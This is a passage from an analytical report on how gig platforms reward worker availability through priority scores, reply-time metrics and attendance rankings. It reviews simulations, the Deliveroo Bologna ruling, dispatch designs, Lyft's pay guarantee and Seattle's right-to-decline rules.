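The scheme relies on how much a reward in one hour changes people's willingness to work in another, which economists call cross-time labour supply elasticity. Surge pricing instead raises pay in the hour when drivers are scarce. The estimates for Platform X fit the theory. Without the score, the company would have been badly short of drivers at 1 and 2 pm, but favoured drivers got their largest pay advantage between 5 and 8 am.

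### Removing the score

Chen and colleagues built a larger model to estimate what would happen without the score. In the model, drivers choose a type of schedule for the day and then decide each hour whether to work. Starting a shift has a one-off cost, which they estimate at 124 CCY, or about two and a half hours' earnings. They then simulated replacing the score with random assignment among nearby drivers, once with fares unchanged and once with the platform able to reset them.

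| Effect of removing the score | Fares fixed | Fares adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Average fare | No change | +7.79% |
| Platform revenue | −12.16% | −1.42% |
| Riders' surplus | −12.16% | −1.42% |
| Drivers' surplus | +0.14% | +0.49% |
| Total surplus | −7.16% | −0.64% |
| Surplus of drivers who keep a favoured schedule | −0.63% | −0.16% |
| Surplus of drivers who already had a flexible schedule | +0.69% | +0.99% |
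| Surplus of drivers who switch to a flexible schedule | +3.51% | +3.81% |
| Share of drivers with a favoured schedule | −11.48 points | −9.98 points |

If fares are fixed, too few drivers work and many riders can't get a car. If the platform can raise fares, some drivers return and some riders give up, ending most of the shortage. In an earlier draft of *Driving the Drivers*, Chen, Luo and Yuan (2022) called these outcomes the short term and the long run. The figures that allow fares to change are the better guide to the effects of a lasting ban on such scores, unless the law also capped fares.

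The abstract of the 2024 version mixes results from the two simulations. The 7.79% rise in fares and the 10% of drivers who switch schedules come from the simulation with adjusted fares, but the 3.51% gain comes from the one with fixed fares. The gain with adjusted fares is 3.81%, and only drivers who switch schedules receive it.

The percentages in the table are also hard to compare with each other because drivers' surplus in this model includes the value of whatever else they could do with the day. At the paper's average of 49 CCY an hour, 24 hours come to nearly 1,200 CCY, so a gain of 0.49% is worth about 6 CCY a day, or roughly $1.

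Riders' surplus is even larger. The paper estimates that a 1% rise in fares cuts demand by about 1.2%, and under its formula, riders' surplus is more than five times what they spend on fares. A 1.42% loss of surplus is therefore worth about 7.6% of that spending. The paper's percentages imply that riders and the platform combined would lose about four times as much money as drivers would gain, and nearly all of that loss would fall on riders.

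This comparison is fragile because the demand estimate has a wide margin of error. The standard 95% range runs from about 0.1% to 2.3%, and the formula makes riders' surplus infinite at any value of 1% or below. The formula also forces riders' surplus and platform revenue to change by the same percentage, so the matching rows in the table aren't two separate findings. The rise in fares also depends on the demand estimate, but it is easier to interpret than the welfare totals.

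The model divides drivers into seven groups by when they prefer to work. With fares fixed, the groups most willing to drive at midday and in the early night lose 0.36% and 0.22% respectively, because they were already working the hours that the score rewarded. Once fares adjust, the midday group loses only 0.02% and every other group gains.

The abstract also says that young, male and local drivers would benefit most. The claim about local drivers has reasonable support, since 69% of favoured drivers came from elsewhere, compared with 53% of the others. The claims about age and sex are much weaker. Favoured drivers were 37.2 years old on average and the others 37.4, and only 2.7% of all drivers were women. Women were more common among drivers with flexible schedules, who gain from the change, and the paper calls the overall effect on women ambiguous.

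The simulations also include only people who drove that December. Anyone who had already quit because the score left them with too little work is missing from the data, so the study may understate how much drivers used to lose by keeping a flexible schedule.

### Priority as a hidden form of pay

Buchholz (2024), a Princeton economist who discussed the paper at the US Federal Trade Commission that November, pointed out that in this model, giving favoured drivers priority for a larger share of trips has the same effect as taking a smaller commission from them. This raises the question of why a company would use priority instead of lowering its commission.

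Buchholz suggested some possible reasons for rewarding long hours with priority rather than higher pay. Priority is harder to see than a pay rate, so it keeps information private. It may also keep drivers on shift longer, because a driver with little idle time has fewer moments to decide to go home. A dispatcher could even assign long trips when drivers most want to stop. It could also match favoured drivers with the best passengers, which a higher wage or lower commission would not do.

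The first reason applies only partly to Platform X, which published its formula but not what a point was worth. The second is more troubling for anyone who cares whether workers can choose their own pace, because it means the dispatcher influences when people stop work as well as when they start.

Buchholz also noted that a platform can balance supply and demand by changing fares, drivers' pay, the quality of service or the matching rule. The 7.79% rise in fares is therefore only one possible result of removing the score. The simulation holds the commission at 20%, but a real company could take less at 1 pm and pay the difference to whoever was driving then. The company would lose revenue, which is presumably why it would prefer the score. But a person who drove only at lunchtime would get the full reward for it without having to build up a month of points.

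### Priority for better workers

Platforms can also give priority to workers who provide better service, which sounds easier to defend. In *More Than a Match*, Chen and Sun (2025) studied a Chinese logistics platform that connects independent drivers with people who need goods moved. Drivers apply for each job, the platform picks one, and the customer can then see that driver's record and cancel without penalty. Customers cancelled about 9% of matches, so the platform had good reason to pick drivers they would accept.

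The data cover 34,802 requests and 3,124 drivers in one city over two weeks of August 2022. Because the platform's rule is secret, Chen and Sun trained a model to predict which applicant would win each job. According to the model, the platform favoured drivers with better behaviour scores and ratings, but also those with more completed orders and more time on the platform. They then split drivers by overall priority into two equal groups. High-priority drivers earned about 15% more per hour than low-priority drivers working at the same time, and customers were about four percentage points more likely to accept them.

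This may not be mainly a reward for quality. High-priority drivers had slightly higher average ratings than the others (4.90 compared with 4.83), but they had completed far more orders (an average of 923 compared with 192) and had been on the platform more than three times as long. They were also more punctual, and customers preferred drivers with more completed orders. Still, a part-time driver builds up orders slowly however good they are, so a score like this can produce a flexibility penalty even if nobody intended it.

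Chen and Sun simulated assigning each job at random among the drivers who applied for it. The platform's commission revenue fell by 3.51%, so the company earned more commission with some priority than with none. High-priority drivers lost 2.37% of their surplus, and low-priority drivers gained around 2%.

Chen and Sun varied the chance that a job would go to a high-priority driver when both high-priority and low-priority drivers had applied. Revenue was highest when that chance was 65%. Above that level, low-priority drivers worked so much less that the platform lost more from having fewer drivers than it gained from fewer cancellations.

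Platform X's drivers could raise their scores within a month by working different hours, but a new driver on the logistics platform cannot quickly gain two years' experience and may reasonably decide to leave. Chen and Sun treat each driver's priority as fixed and describe their paper as very preliminary. If some low-priority drivers would stay and improve their records to move up, the best level of priority for the platform could be higher than 65%.

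## Scores for fast replies and reliable attendance

A worker can accept every job, put in long hours and still lose work by answering slowly or missing a shift. Scores for reply speed are common on marketplaces for freelance work and household tasks. Customers on these marketplaces usually pick the worker, but the software orders the list they pick from, so search ranking works much like a priority score.

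### Reply times and search rankings

On Taskrabbit, people hire help with jobs such as mounting a television. According to Taskrabbit's *How Search Ranking & Tasker Analytics Work*, US guidance last updated in May 2024, workers move up the search results by accepting and completing tasks, and move down if they don't. Those near the top typically get more invitations, which gives them more chances to stay there.

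Taskrabbit workers automatically forfeit a job if they don't message the client and accept the invitation before its deadline, according to the company's *Making Sense of Tasking Time* (2023). Its *New to Tasking?* (2023) warns that a forfeited job can hurt a worker's performance measures, and recommends answering daytime invitations within an hour.

Taskrabbit says refusals do no harm as long as a worker refuses or cancels no more often than others in the same city. Under this rule, some workers will always be above the average, however rarely everyone refuses. If others in the city started accepting more jobs, a worker's refusal rate could begin to count against them even though it hadn't changed.

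Taskrabbit workers usually need three consecutive free hours to appear in searches, according to the company's *How Do I Get More Tasks?*, so clients may not see a parent who has only two hours free between school runs.

Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, is testing a tag that shows clients how quickly a freelancer replies. Upwork's *What's the responsiveness tag* lists five bands, from 0–4 hours to more than 24, based on a freelancer's average reply time over the last 90 days. To get the tag, freelancers must have replied to clients at least five times.

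An average is a poor choice for this, because a few long gaps can outweigh many quick replies. Suppose a freelancer takes an hour to answer each of nine messages, but a tenth arrives at 6 pm on Friday and waits until 8 am on Monday. That reply took 62 hours, so:

average = (9 × 1 + 62) ÷ 10 = 7.1 hours

The tag would show 4–8 hours. With two such weekends in ten messages, it would show 12–24 hours. The median, or middle value, would be one hour in both cases. Upwork doesn't say whether it leaves out nights and weekends. If it counts them, time zones also affect the tag. A message sent from San Francisco at 4 pm reaches London at midnight, so a reply at 9 am would count as taking nine hours.

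The tag may have no effect on search rankings. Upwork mentions only its effect on clients, saying they are more likely to hire people who respond quickly. *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work* (Wang, 2026) says rankings do depend on another measure, the Job Success Score. Upwork's *What factors affect my Job Success Score* lists client feedback, long-term clients and completed contracts among the things that raise it.

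Still, Upwork encourages speed in other ways. *Respond to messages and invites quickly* advises freelancers to reply within two hours when possible. It also says that Upwork doesn't automatically track how fast they respond, which is hard to reconcile with a tag that updates every week. Upwork also sells a badge, priced by the week in the site's own credits, that lets clients filter for freelancers who are available now. Freelancers pay for the badge even if it brings them no work.

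Fiverr, another freelance marketplace, uses a threshold instead of an average. Fiverr's *Achieving levels* defines the response rate as the share of new messages that a freelancer answers within 24 hours, measured over 90 days. The top level requires a rate of 90%, according to Fiverr's *Top Rated freelancers*. Sleeping hurts a freelancer's score much less under this system than under an average, because a reply after 23 hours counts as much as one after five minutes.

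Airtasker, a marketplace for household and other tasks, is more demanding. Its *How our offer ranking system works* lists replying to customers within 30 minutes among the tips for ranking higher. Airtasker ranks workers' offers using a machine-learning model trained on the offers customers have chosen, so the model may learn to favour fast replies if customers do.

Workers can't easily tell whether any of these measures has cost them work. Wang points out that a freelancer may become less visible because of falling demand, clients' preferences, changes to a profile or action by the platform, but the freelancer sees only a drop in invitations.

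### On call without a score

Some platforms reward speed without scoring it. On Amazon Mechanical Turk and similar crowdwork sites, clients post small online jobs such as labelling images, and the first worker to accept a job gets it. Lascău, Brumby and colleagues (2024), in *Sometimes It's Like Putting the Track in Front of the Rushing Train*, describe these workers as *on call*, meaning that they must wait and search, often unpaid, because the platform doesn't assign jobs and nobody can predict when they will appear.

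Researchers recruited 19 people in the United States who earned more than half their income from crowdwork, and analysed diaries from 18 of them. Participants marked the hours they planned to work over the coming week, then recorded what they were doing every ten minutes for one day.

| Average for the day | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Start of work | 8:06 am | 8:21 am |
| End of work | 6:23 pm | 7:00 pm |
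| Time worked | 8 h 17 min | 6 h 13 min |
| Separate periods of work | 3 | 6 |
| Length of each period | 3 h 22 min | 1 h 24 min |

The time worked includes 1 hour 23 minutes (22%) of unpaid waiting and searching. That leaves 4 hours 50 minutes for the jobs, in a day that lasted more than ten and a half hours from start to finish.

The doubling in the number of work periods probably overstates the disruption. Participants planned in 15-minute blocks, and few people plan short breaks a week ahead, but a recorded break of ten minutes was enough to split one period into two. The reported standard deviation for waiting and searching, 3 hours 30 minutes, is either a misprint or a sign that a few people did nearly all of it. The two-hour shortfall is better supported, although the study had no comparison group, and people with assigned work may also overestimate how much they will do.

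Earlier interviews, which Lascău and colleagues summarise, suggested that this kind of work also takes over people's free time. Lehdonvirta's ten interviewees found it hard to stop thinking about jobs they might be missing. Williams and colleagues spoke to 21 full-time crowdworkers, some of whom interrupted family time or rest when alerted to a new job. The diaries showed less intrusion into free time, since people mostly kept to their planned start and finish times and didn't make up the lost hours in the evening. But with only 18 participants, the study could easily have missed an extra hour of evening work.

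In a second study, Lascău and colleagues asked 12 crowdworkers to record their screens for 90 minutes. They report that participants spent 17% of the time waiting and searching, but their averages for the two activities add up to 29 minutes, which would be about 31% of a session. When few jobs were available, participants watched television or browsed the internet while keeping an eye on the platform. When they had six or more jobs queued up, they took no breaks. On 34 occasions, a participant switched away from a job to grab another.

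One participant had set a tool to catch only jobs paying more than $2.99. After ten minutes with no jobs, the worker lowered the minimum to $1.99, and the tool caught five within 12 minutes. Another participant was two-thirds of the way through a psychology experiment when a message suggested taking a break. The worker had less than ten minutes left and carried on, but ran out of time and got no pay.

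Unpaid time substantially reduces wages that are already low. Lascău and colleagues cite research by Toxtli and colleagues in which hourly pay fell from $3.76 to $2.83 once unpaid work was counted. They suggest paying enough for each job to cover this time, which would also give clients and platforms a reason to reduce it.

These workers never had a response-time score, so removing one wouldn't help them. A platform could instead assign the jobs, or keep each one open for a while and then choose among everyone who wanted it.

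### The Deliveroo case in Bologna

Deliveroo's Italian riders booked their shifts in advance. An algorithm nicknamed Frank scored each rider on reliability and participation and let those with the highest scores choose first, according to Fondazione Marco Biagi's *Italy, Order of the Court of Bologna*. Three trade unions challenged the system in December 2019, and the Court of Bologna ruled on 31 December 2020.

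A rider's reliability index fell if they failed to cancel a booked shift at least 24 hours before it started. VICE's *Court Rules Deliveroo Used Discriminatory Algorithm* reports that more reliable riders got the first choice of busy shifts. The reason for a late cancellation made no difference. According to IOE, an employers' organisation, even riders who were ill dropped down the ranking and had to work their way back up.

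The court found that this was indirect discrimination, where a rule that applies to everyone puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. It objected that Frank treated absences for sickness, emergencies and strikes, which the law protects, like any other absence, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Italy*. Because unions brought the claim, it also mattered whether anti-discrimination law covers union activity. Purificato argues in *Behind the Scenes of Deliveroo's Algorithm* that it does.

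The 24-hour limit made matters worse for riders with the best reasons to cancel. A rider who developed a fever on Thursday afternoon could not cancel that evening's shift without penalty, although one who had merely lost interest by Tuesday could. Strikers had to either give Deliveroo a day to find replacements, which would weaken the strike, or lose their place in the queue for future shifts.

The ruling had little immediate effect on how riders booked shifts. Deliveroo told the court it had stopped using the algorithm by 2 November 2020, making the unions' demands moot. After the ruling, a spokesperson called it a "historic optional booking model" that Deliveroo no longer used in Italy or elsewhere, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Italian court rules against 'discriminatory' rider-ranking algorithm*. Calling the system optional is a weak defence if riders had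 to use it to get the busy shifts.

The case did show that a court can rule against a scoring system without examining its algorithm. IOE notes that the judges could not review the algorithm's content, so they looked at the rules, incentives and sanctions that riders faced. CGIL, the union confederation behind the case, called the decision a turning point for workers' rights in the digital world.

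### Four absences with the same score

If four riders each book twenty shifts and miss one without notice, they all get an attendance score of 95%. The score is the same whether a rider forgot, had a fever, was on strike, or was exhausted and decided to rest.

Only the rider who forgot was careless. The rider who rested broke a commitment, but the fault was in not giving notice, and the same decision a day earlier would have caused little trouble. The other two had reasons that the law protects. A platform that stores only the final percentage can't treat these riders differently.

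Counting different kinds of absence together also makes the score worse at predicting who will turn up next week. Someone who often forgets shifts may well forget another, but a rider who has just recovered from flu is probably as reliable as before. Reply times have a similar problem, because an eight-hour gap may mean that a freelancer ignored a client, was working for someone else or was asleep.

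Fiverr partly distinguishes taking time off from failing to reply. Freelancers can mark themselves as away without lowering their response rate, according to Fiverr's *Setting Availability for freelancers*. The site removes their services from search results while they are away, which is reasonable because they aren't taking orders. But being away for more than 30 days in any 180 may affect their ranking, so a five-week illness could still leave them with less work after they return.

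### Customers still need to know who will turn up

Customers have good reason to care about attendance. Someone who takes a morning off work to wait for a worker who never arrives loses that morning, whether the worker was ill or forgot. Speed can matter too, as when a pipe bursts. Taskrabbit says unanswered invitations and late confirmations are the main reason tasks fail, but it gives no figures.

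This argument is stronger for household tasks than for meal delivery. A Taskrabbit client has chosen a particular person, and a replacement may take days to find. A Deliveroo customer only needs some rider to bring the food, so the company can plan for absences across the whole workforce. If riders miss one shift in twenty and Deliveroo needs 100 of them on a Friday night, it can book about 105. Booking extra riders covers ordinary illness but not a strike, when many riders deliberately stay away at once.

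Customers who depend on one person need to know whether that worker is free at the right time, how often the worker keeps appointments and, for urgent jobs, how soon a reply is likely. Even these customers don't need a single score for everything, so a marketplace can show the three measures separately and leave excused absences out of the record of kept appointments.

Excusing absences creates problems too. Some people will lie about being ill, and a platform that checked their claims would have to ask for medical details it has little business holding. Deliveroo could have avoided these problems by ignoring, say, the first two late cancellations in every fifty shifts, whatever the reason. That would cover most colds and the occasional evening of exhaustion, but a rider on strike for a week would soon use up the allowance.

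## What availability rewards gain for customers and cost workers

The best argument for availability rewards is that when a worker declines a job, the customer has to wait while the dispatcher finds someone else, and some customers give up. A worker who can decline without losing anything has little reason to consider the effect on customers.

### How a decline delays a ride

*Non-Exclusive Notifications for Ride-Hailing at Lyft II* (Ekbatani, Niazadeh and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between the University of Chicago and Lyft, explains where the delay comes from. Lyft's dispatcher runs in cycles of a few seconds and has traditionally offered each ride to one driver, who may have ten or twenty seconds to answer. If the driver declines or doesn't reply, the ride goes back into the pool until a later cycle. The driver can't receive another offer while the first is open, so letting it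 expire may also delay a second passenger.

For most rides this adds little. Castro, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Randomized FIFO Mechanisms*, studied airport queues and put the delay at about ten seconds per decline. If every driver has the same chance *p* of accepting, then

average delay = 10 seconds × (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

That is about one second when drivers accept 90% of offers, ten seconds when they accept 50%, and 40 seconds when they accept 20%.

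But drivers tend to turn down the same rides. At Chicago's O'Hare airport, a short trip pays $10 to $20 on average, while a long one can pay about $60. Drivers wait in a virtual queue, and whoever has waited longest gets the next offer. In busy hours, a driver at the front who declines gets another offer within seconds, so holding out for a long trip adds almost no waiting time. If the first twelve drivers refuse a short trip, that takes two minutes, and the passenger has very likely cancelled before the offer reaches drivers further back who might have taken it.

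Castro and colleagues, one of whom worked at Uber, modelled this queue with self-interested drivers. In the model, most trips other than the best-paid went unserved, and drivers also did badly because they spent too long in the queue.

The argument for rewarding availability is strongest in busy places where pay varies a lot from job to job. On a quiet evening, the long wait for another order already discourages workers from declining jobs.

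### Places that drivers avoid

Selective drivers do the most harm to people who live where few drivers want to go. *HCRide* (2025), which draws on more than a million ride-hailing orders, found that waiting times differed greatly between the central business district and the suburbs. Drivers in the study also said they prefer to work in certain areas, such as near home or the airport, but often get orders elsewhere.

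These two complaints conflict, because a dispatcher that kept every driver in their favourite area would probably make some suburban passengers wait even longer. But we can't tell from the orders how much of the gap comes from drivers declining trips, since suburbs may also have fewer drivers nearby.

Penalizing drivers for declining trips is a crude way to get unpopular trips served. Castro and colleagues point out that when drivers must accept every trip, chance determines whether they get $9 or over $60 after perhaps two hours in line. Drivers who keep getting low-paying trips will eventually leave. Hiding the destination doesn't fully work either, because experienced drivers phone the passenger and ask.

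They propose changing the order of offers instead. The dispatcher divides the queue into groups, such as the first ten drivers and the next ten. It offers each trip to a random driver in the first group. If that driver declines, it offers the trip to a random driver in the next group, and so on. A short trip gets far down the queue after only a few declines, and drivers there have a reason to take it because it saves them the rest of the wait. Drivers at the front can no longer count on another offer within seconds. Drivers keep their place when they decline. In the model, this rule completes as many trips as any rule could, and in simulations with Chicago data it raised drivers' earnings.

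Ekbatani and colleagues study another option, offering a ride to several drivers at once. If each of three drivers has a 50% chance of accepting, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%. In simulations with Lyft's data, this shortened the time to find a driver and increased completed matches. The simulations assume that drivers would keep accepting at the same rate, which is doubtful because a driver who accepts may still lose the ride to another driver.

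The dispatcher must also decide who gets the ride if several drivers accept. Giving it to whoever answers first is faster, but it creates the same kind of race as on Mechanical Turk. Waiting for all the answers and then picking the best-placed driver takes longer but avoids the race.

### Would drivers earn more if they couldn't choose?

When a driver declines a booking, it may cost other drivers money too. Zhang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *The Design of Centralized Matching Systems on Two-Sided Platforms*, used GPS and transaction records from a large Singapore taxi operator. The operator broadcast each booking to several nearby drivers, who saw its details and chose whether to bid. The researchers modelled how drivers choose bookings and where to drive next over a whole shift, and how passengers choose between booking a taxi, hailing one in the street and travelling some other way.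 They then simulated a dispatcher that assigns bookings automatically.

Drivers' average earnings rose. Under the old system, drivers spent a lot of time without passengers while waiting for better trips. They could no longer pick the good trips, but the extra trips they completed more than made up for the loss. When the simulation let demand respond, shorter waits attracted more passengers and earnings rose further. Passengers gained in both versions of the simulation, but the long-run benefits differed between booked trips and street hails.

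This is a stronger argument for availability rewards than any argument about customers. If each driver gains by being choosy but all of them lose when everyone is, drivers could reasonably prefer a rule that makes everybody accept more jobs, even though each would like to be exempt.

The result warrants caution because it comes from a simulation, not a trial. The simulation also compares free choice with almost none, so it doesn't show what a milder reward would do. The drivers in the model are already working a shift, so a system that suits them may not suit someone who opens an app for an hour after work.

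Higher earnings don't necessarily make drivers better off. A driver may decline a job because they are tired, feel unsafe in an area or need to get home, and an automatic dispatcher has no information about these reasons. Zhang and colleagues accept that losing the choice to decline harms drivers and suggest that platforms find ways to compensate them for it.

Being choosy can also lead to better matches. *The Efficiency of A Dynamic Decentralized Two-sided Matching Market* found that when people wait strategically for a good match, average match quality rises but the number of matches falls. In its simulations, a central algorithm could improve both, partly by making matches less often, which gave it more options each time. A platform could get some of the gain this way without making anyone accept more offers.

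### What platforms gain from control

In *Ride-Hailing Networks with Strategic Drivers*, Afèche, Liu and Maglaras (2023) worked out how much a platform can gain by taking decisions away from drivers. In their model, the platform can control which ride requests it accepts and where empty cars go. Neither control penalises drivers for declining rides, so the results apply only indirectly to availability rewards.

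The main version has a busy area and a quiet one, with fixed fares and a fixed commission. Drivers decide whether to work at all. When they drop someone off in the quiet area, they also decide whether to wait there or drive empty to the busy area at their own expense, and too many of them wait.

In an example with three areas, a platform that directs the cars needs 15 to serve every passenger, with 12 carrying people and three relocating. If drivers decide for themselves, the platform needs 24, because drivers find relocating worthwhile only when nine other cars are sitting idle.

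The gain depends on how lopsided demand is. For one set of assumptions in the two-area version, Afèche and colleagues calculated these upper limits:

| Trips from the busy area to the quiet one, for each trip the other way | Most that controlling requests can add to revenue | Most that directing empty cars can then add |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 43% | 25% |
| 5 | 150% | 100% |
| 10 | 319% | 225% |

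Imbalances like these occur in practice. On one Manhattan route in May 2016, morning taxi trips in one direction outnumbered trips in the other by almost ten to one. But the percentages are upper limits that a platform would approach only if drivers' willingness to work followed a particular pattern. Neither control helps when drivers are very scarce or very plentiful.

More control never reduces the platform's revenue in this model, but it can hurt drivers. A platform that controls requests but not cars sometimes earns the most by rejecting passengers in the quiet area, even while drivers sit idle there, to push them towards the busy area. The drivers pay for the empty trip and can earn less profit as a result. Full central control avoids this, and drivers' profits are at least as high as under the other arrangements.

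How the platform and its drivers share the gain depends on how easily the platform can find more drivers. If slightly higher profits for drivers attract many newcomers, the platform gains a lot and each driver gains very little. The same is probably true of availability rewards, since a company has little reason to pass on its savings in a city where many people are willing to drive.

### What choosing one's hours is worth

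People value deciding when to work, and that weighs against all this. The final version of *The Value of Flexible Work* (2019), by a different team from the Platform X study, estimated this value from Uber drivers' hourly earnings and driving records. Chen and colleagues started from the *reservation wage*, the least a person would accept for an hour's work, which changes from hour to hour.

Suppose driving pays $20 an hour. A parent would drive for as little as $12 on a weekday morning but would want at least $35 at 3 pm, when school ends. If the parent can choose, they drive in the morning and gain $8. If the job requires both hours, they gain $8, lose $15 and are better off not driving at all.

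This is why the study found such large gains from flexibility. If drivers had to work inflexible hours at the same pay, they would cut their hours by more than two-thirds. Uber supplied the data and had a right to review the paper, but only to check that it didn't present confidential information misleadingly.

An availability reward harms workers much less than a rigid schedule would, because they can still take time off, but give up more when they do. In the Platform X simulations, removing the score raised drivers' surplus by less than 1%. The Uber estimates cover only flexibility over hours and leave out the value of turning down a particular job. They still give platforms a reason for restraint, because a reward that works too much like a fixed schedule could drive away more hours of work than it secures.

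### Long hours, fatigue and stress

A score that rewards long days, or driving after 7 pm as Platform X's did, could plausibly put more tired drivers on the road. But the drivers Platform X's score favoured worked about as much as people in ordinary full-time jobs, and many of them might have worked that much without it.

Comparing crash rates between high-tier and low-tier workers wouldn't reveal much, because people in high tiers may drive more, drive at different hours and have more experience. Researchers could learn more if a company introduced a reward in some cities before others and they compared how crashes per mile changed. They could also compare couriers just above an 85% acceptance-rate threshold with couriers just below it, since the two groups should be alike in most other ways. This comparison could still mislead if the more careful couriers make sure they stay above the threshold.

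A survey taken at a single moment is much weaker evidence of cause, because feeling controlled by an app may make people more stressed, or stress may make the app feel more controlling.

Arunkumar, Nivethitha and colleagues (2025) surveyed 464 delivery, ride-hailing and logistics workers in Indian cities for *When Algorithms Manage Humans*. They asked whether supportive practices such as training and clear feedback improve well-being and performance by making workers feel that they and the company have lasting obligations to each other. They also tested whether this benefit changes as algorithmic control increases. They used double machine learning, which involves predicting workers' answers from traits such as age, experience and platform, then looking for relationships in what the predictions leave unexplained.

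The benefit to well-being was about the same at every level of control, but the benefit to performance fell by roughly half at moderate levels and recovered at high ones.

This doesn't mean that algorithmic control is harmless. The study estimates whether control changes the benefit of supportive management, and its method removes any direct effect of control on well-being, so the result would look the same if tighter control lowered everyone's well-being equally.

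The estimate for well-being also depends on the method. A conventional regression on the same data gave a small negative estimate, while the new method gave a positive one. Arunkumar and colleagues suggest that performance recovers when strict rules are clear, but they acknowledge that their scale mainly measured how intense the control felt, not how clear it was. The study didn't separate pressure to accept jobs or stay online from other kinds of control, so it can't show whether availability rewards in particular cause stress.

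### Can better pay terms bring in enough drivers?

A platform that needs more drivers could offer them clearer and more secure pay instead of penalising refusals. Lyft did something like this in February 2024, when it guaranteed drivers in its major markets at least 70% of what their passengers paid each week, after external fees. It also began showing drivers what the passenger paid and what Lyft kept for each ride. Other markets followed three months later.

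Li, Liu and Sundararajan (2026), in *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies*, used the delay as a natural experiment. They compared drivers in the Los Angeles area with drivers in two neighbouring markets, using data from about 47 million rides. They estimated that weekly hours rose by 8.6% to 33.3%, depending on the method.

The lower figure, 8.6%, is safer. Drivers entered the affected group by completing a trip in the Los Angeles area, which excluded people who had stopped driving and could by itself make the group look more active. Li and colleagues adjusted for drivers' past activity and report that a placebo test on the previous year's data supports their conclusion. They got the 8.6% from their narrowest comparison, using 1,335 drivers who had worked only in Los Angeles and comparing their behaviour with the year before.

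"Hours" here means the time from accepting a ride to dropping off the passenger, excluding time spent waiting for a request. Some of the increase could therefore come from drivers getting more rides in the same time online.

The guarantee doesn't seem to explain the whole increase in hours. Drivers who had already received more than 70% in every earlier week still increased their hours by 30.7%, compared with 41.7% for the rest. Both figures come from the method that gives the largest effects, so the gap between them is more informative than their size. It is hard to credit the rest of the increase to transparency, because even drivers who were already above 70% may have liked having a guaranteed minimum.

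Waits fell by about 3% for customers in the busiest areas, but the wait per trip rose by about 2% for passengers of the affected drivers. Those drivers also cancelled slightly more often and took a larger share of their trips from high-demand places. Better-informed drivers may be choosier, in which case people in unpopular areas would gain least.

Some of the extra hours may also have come from rival apps, since preliminary results show larger increases among drivers who used several apps. The policy changed how drivers were paid but kept the same consequences for declining work. It therefore supports the idea that good terms attract drivers, but doesn't show that a platform could drop its penalties and still serve everyone.

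In *Managing Multihoming Workers in the Gig Economy* (2025), Allon, Cohen and colleagues studied a New York platform that guarantees drivers an hourly rate while they are available. About two-thirds of its drivers switched between apps more often than not. In simulations, steady rates kept drivers on the platform better than pay that varied with demand, and bonuses for uninterrupted work also helped. Making it harder to log off could backfire, because drivers moved to the rival app sooner.

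The hourly guarantee also rewards availability, and in the model drivers must accept the rides they get. But they know what an hour of availability will earn them, while Platform X's drivers could only guess.

### Full-timers and part-timers want different things

People who already drive all day may welcome a score that rewards it. In *Implications of Worker Classification in On-Demand Economy*, Hu, Zhang and Wang model how such full-timers and part-timers affect each other, and cite estimates that part-timers make up 52–66% of the workforce.

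In the model, a company can attract full-timers by paying well at busy times and badly at quiet ones, because they care about their total pay. Suppose a full-timer has given up a job that paid $15 an hour and will now drive in any hour that pays at least $5. The company could pay $25 in busy hours and $5 in quiet ones. If the day has equal numbers of each, the driver averages $15 an hour and is no better off than in the old job.

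Now suppose the company also needs part-timers. Those who are free only in busy hours want $25, and those who are free only in quiet hours want $12. The company has to raise quiet-time pay to $12, and the full-timer's average rises to $18.50. Part-timers compete with full-timers for rides, but they also push up everyone's pay because they are willing to stay home if the pay is too low.

Hu and colleagues therefore warn that treating all gig workers as employees could leave full-timers worse off, if part-timers quit and the company no longer has to attract them. Requiring a minimum wage and some benefits while people remain free to log in may instead draw in so many workers that full-timers spend more of their time waiting.

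They suggest giving full-timers priority for rides as a possible remedy for both. This is the most sympathetic argument for a score like Platform X's, since priority would send work to the people who depend on it most. But if the priority were strong enough to drive part-timers away, full-timers could lose the upward pressure that part-timers had put on pay.

The Lyft data also suggest that full-time drivers respond more strongly than part-timers to clearer pay. Full-timers increased their hours by about 46% and part-timers by about 36%. These estimates again come from the method with the largest effects. Clearer pay brought in more work from both groups without moving anyone back in the queue.

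### Who gains and who loses

In the table below, evidence is *moderate* if it comes from real work records or simulations based on them, and *weak* if it comes from theory alone or a survey that can't show causation. None of the evidence comes from a randomised trial of an availability reward.

| Group | Likely effect of availability rewards | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Customers in general | Gain from shorter waits and fewer failed requests | Moderate. Declines clearly cause delay, but the size of the gain comes from simulations |
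| Customers in places drivers avoid | Gain if the reward makes drivers take unpopular trips | Weak to moderate. Castro and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues support it, but changing the order of offers may work as well |
| Platforms | Gain revenue, up to a point | Moderate. Simulations of two Chinese platforms agree, though too much priority drives other workers away |
| Full-timers who already work the favoured hours | Gain more offers and less idle time | Moderate. Platform X's records show higher hourly pay, but part of the gap may have other causes |
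| Part-timers and people who decline often | Lose offers, hourly pay or information about trips | Moderate for part-timers. For people who decline, company rules confirm the penalties but not what they cost |
| Drivers as a whole | Unclear | Simulations disagree. Automatic assignment raised earnings in Singapore, while removing Platform X's score slightly raised drivers' surplus |
| Workers' health and safety | Possible harm from longer hours and less rest | Weak. Arunkumar and colleagues didn't test this directly |

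## Laws on refusing work and logging off

Some governments now limit what companies can do to workers who decline jobs or log off, but the protection depends on the law's wording. California's section 7451, for example, protects drivers' access to the app if they refuse a specific request, but a company that removed drivers for a low acceptance rate could argue that it did not remove them for refusing any specific request. The clause also covers only access, so it does little for a driver who still has the app but gets fewer offers.

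### Seattle's right to decline

Seattle's App-Based Worker Minimum Payment Ordinance, in force since 13 January 2024, goes further. It sets minimum pay and lets workers choose when to log on, for how long, and which offers to accept. Companies may not take "adverse actions" against workers for using these rights, according to Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Minimum Payment Ordinance Questions and Answers* (2025). These rights cover three of the four parts of chosen pace, but not how quickly workers must reply.

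Seattle gives workers an unusually strong right to log on. Companies must let them be logged in on any date, at any time and for as long as they like, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *Final Rules, Seattle Municipal Code 8.37* (2024). The exceptions are permitted deactivations and safety limits on consecutive hours. The ordinance also treats a shift as a kind of offer, so workers can refuse a shift as freely as a single delivery.

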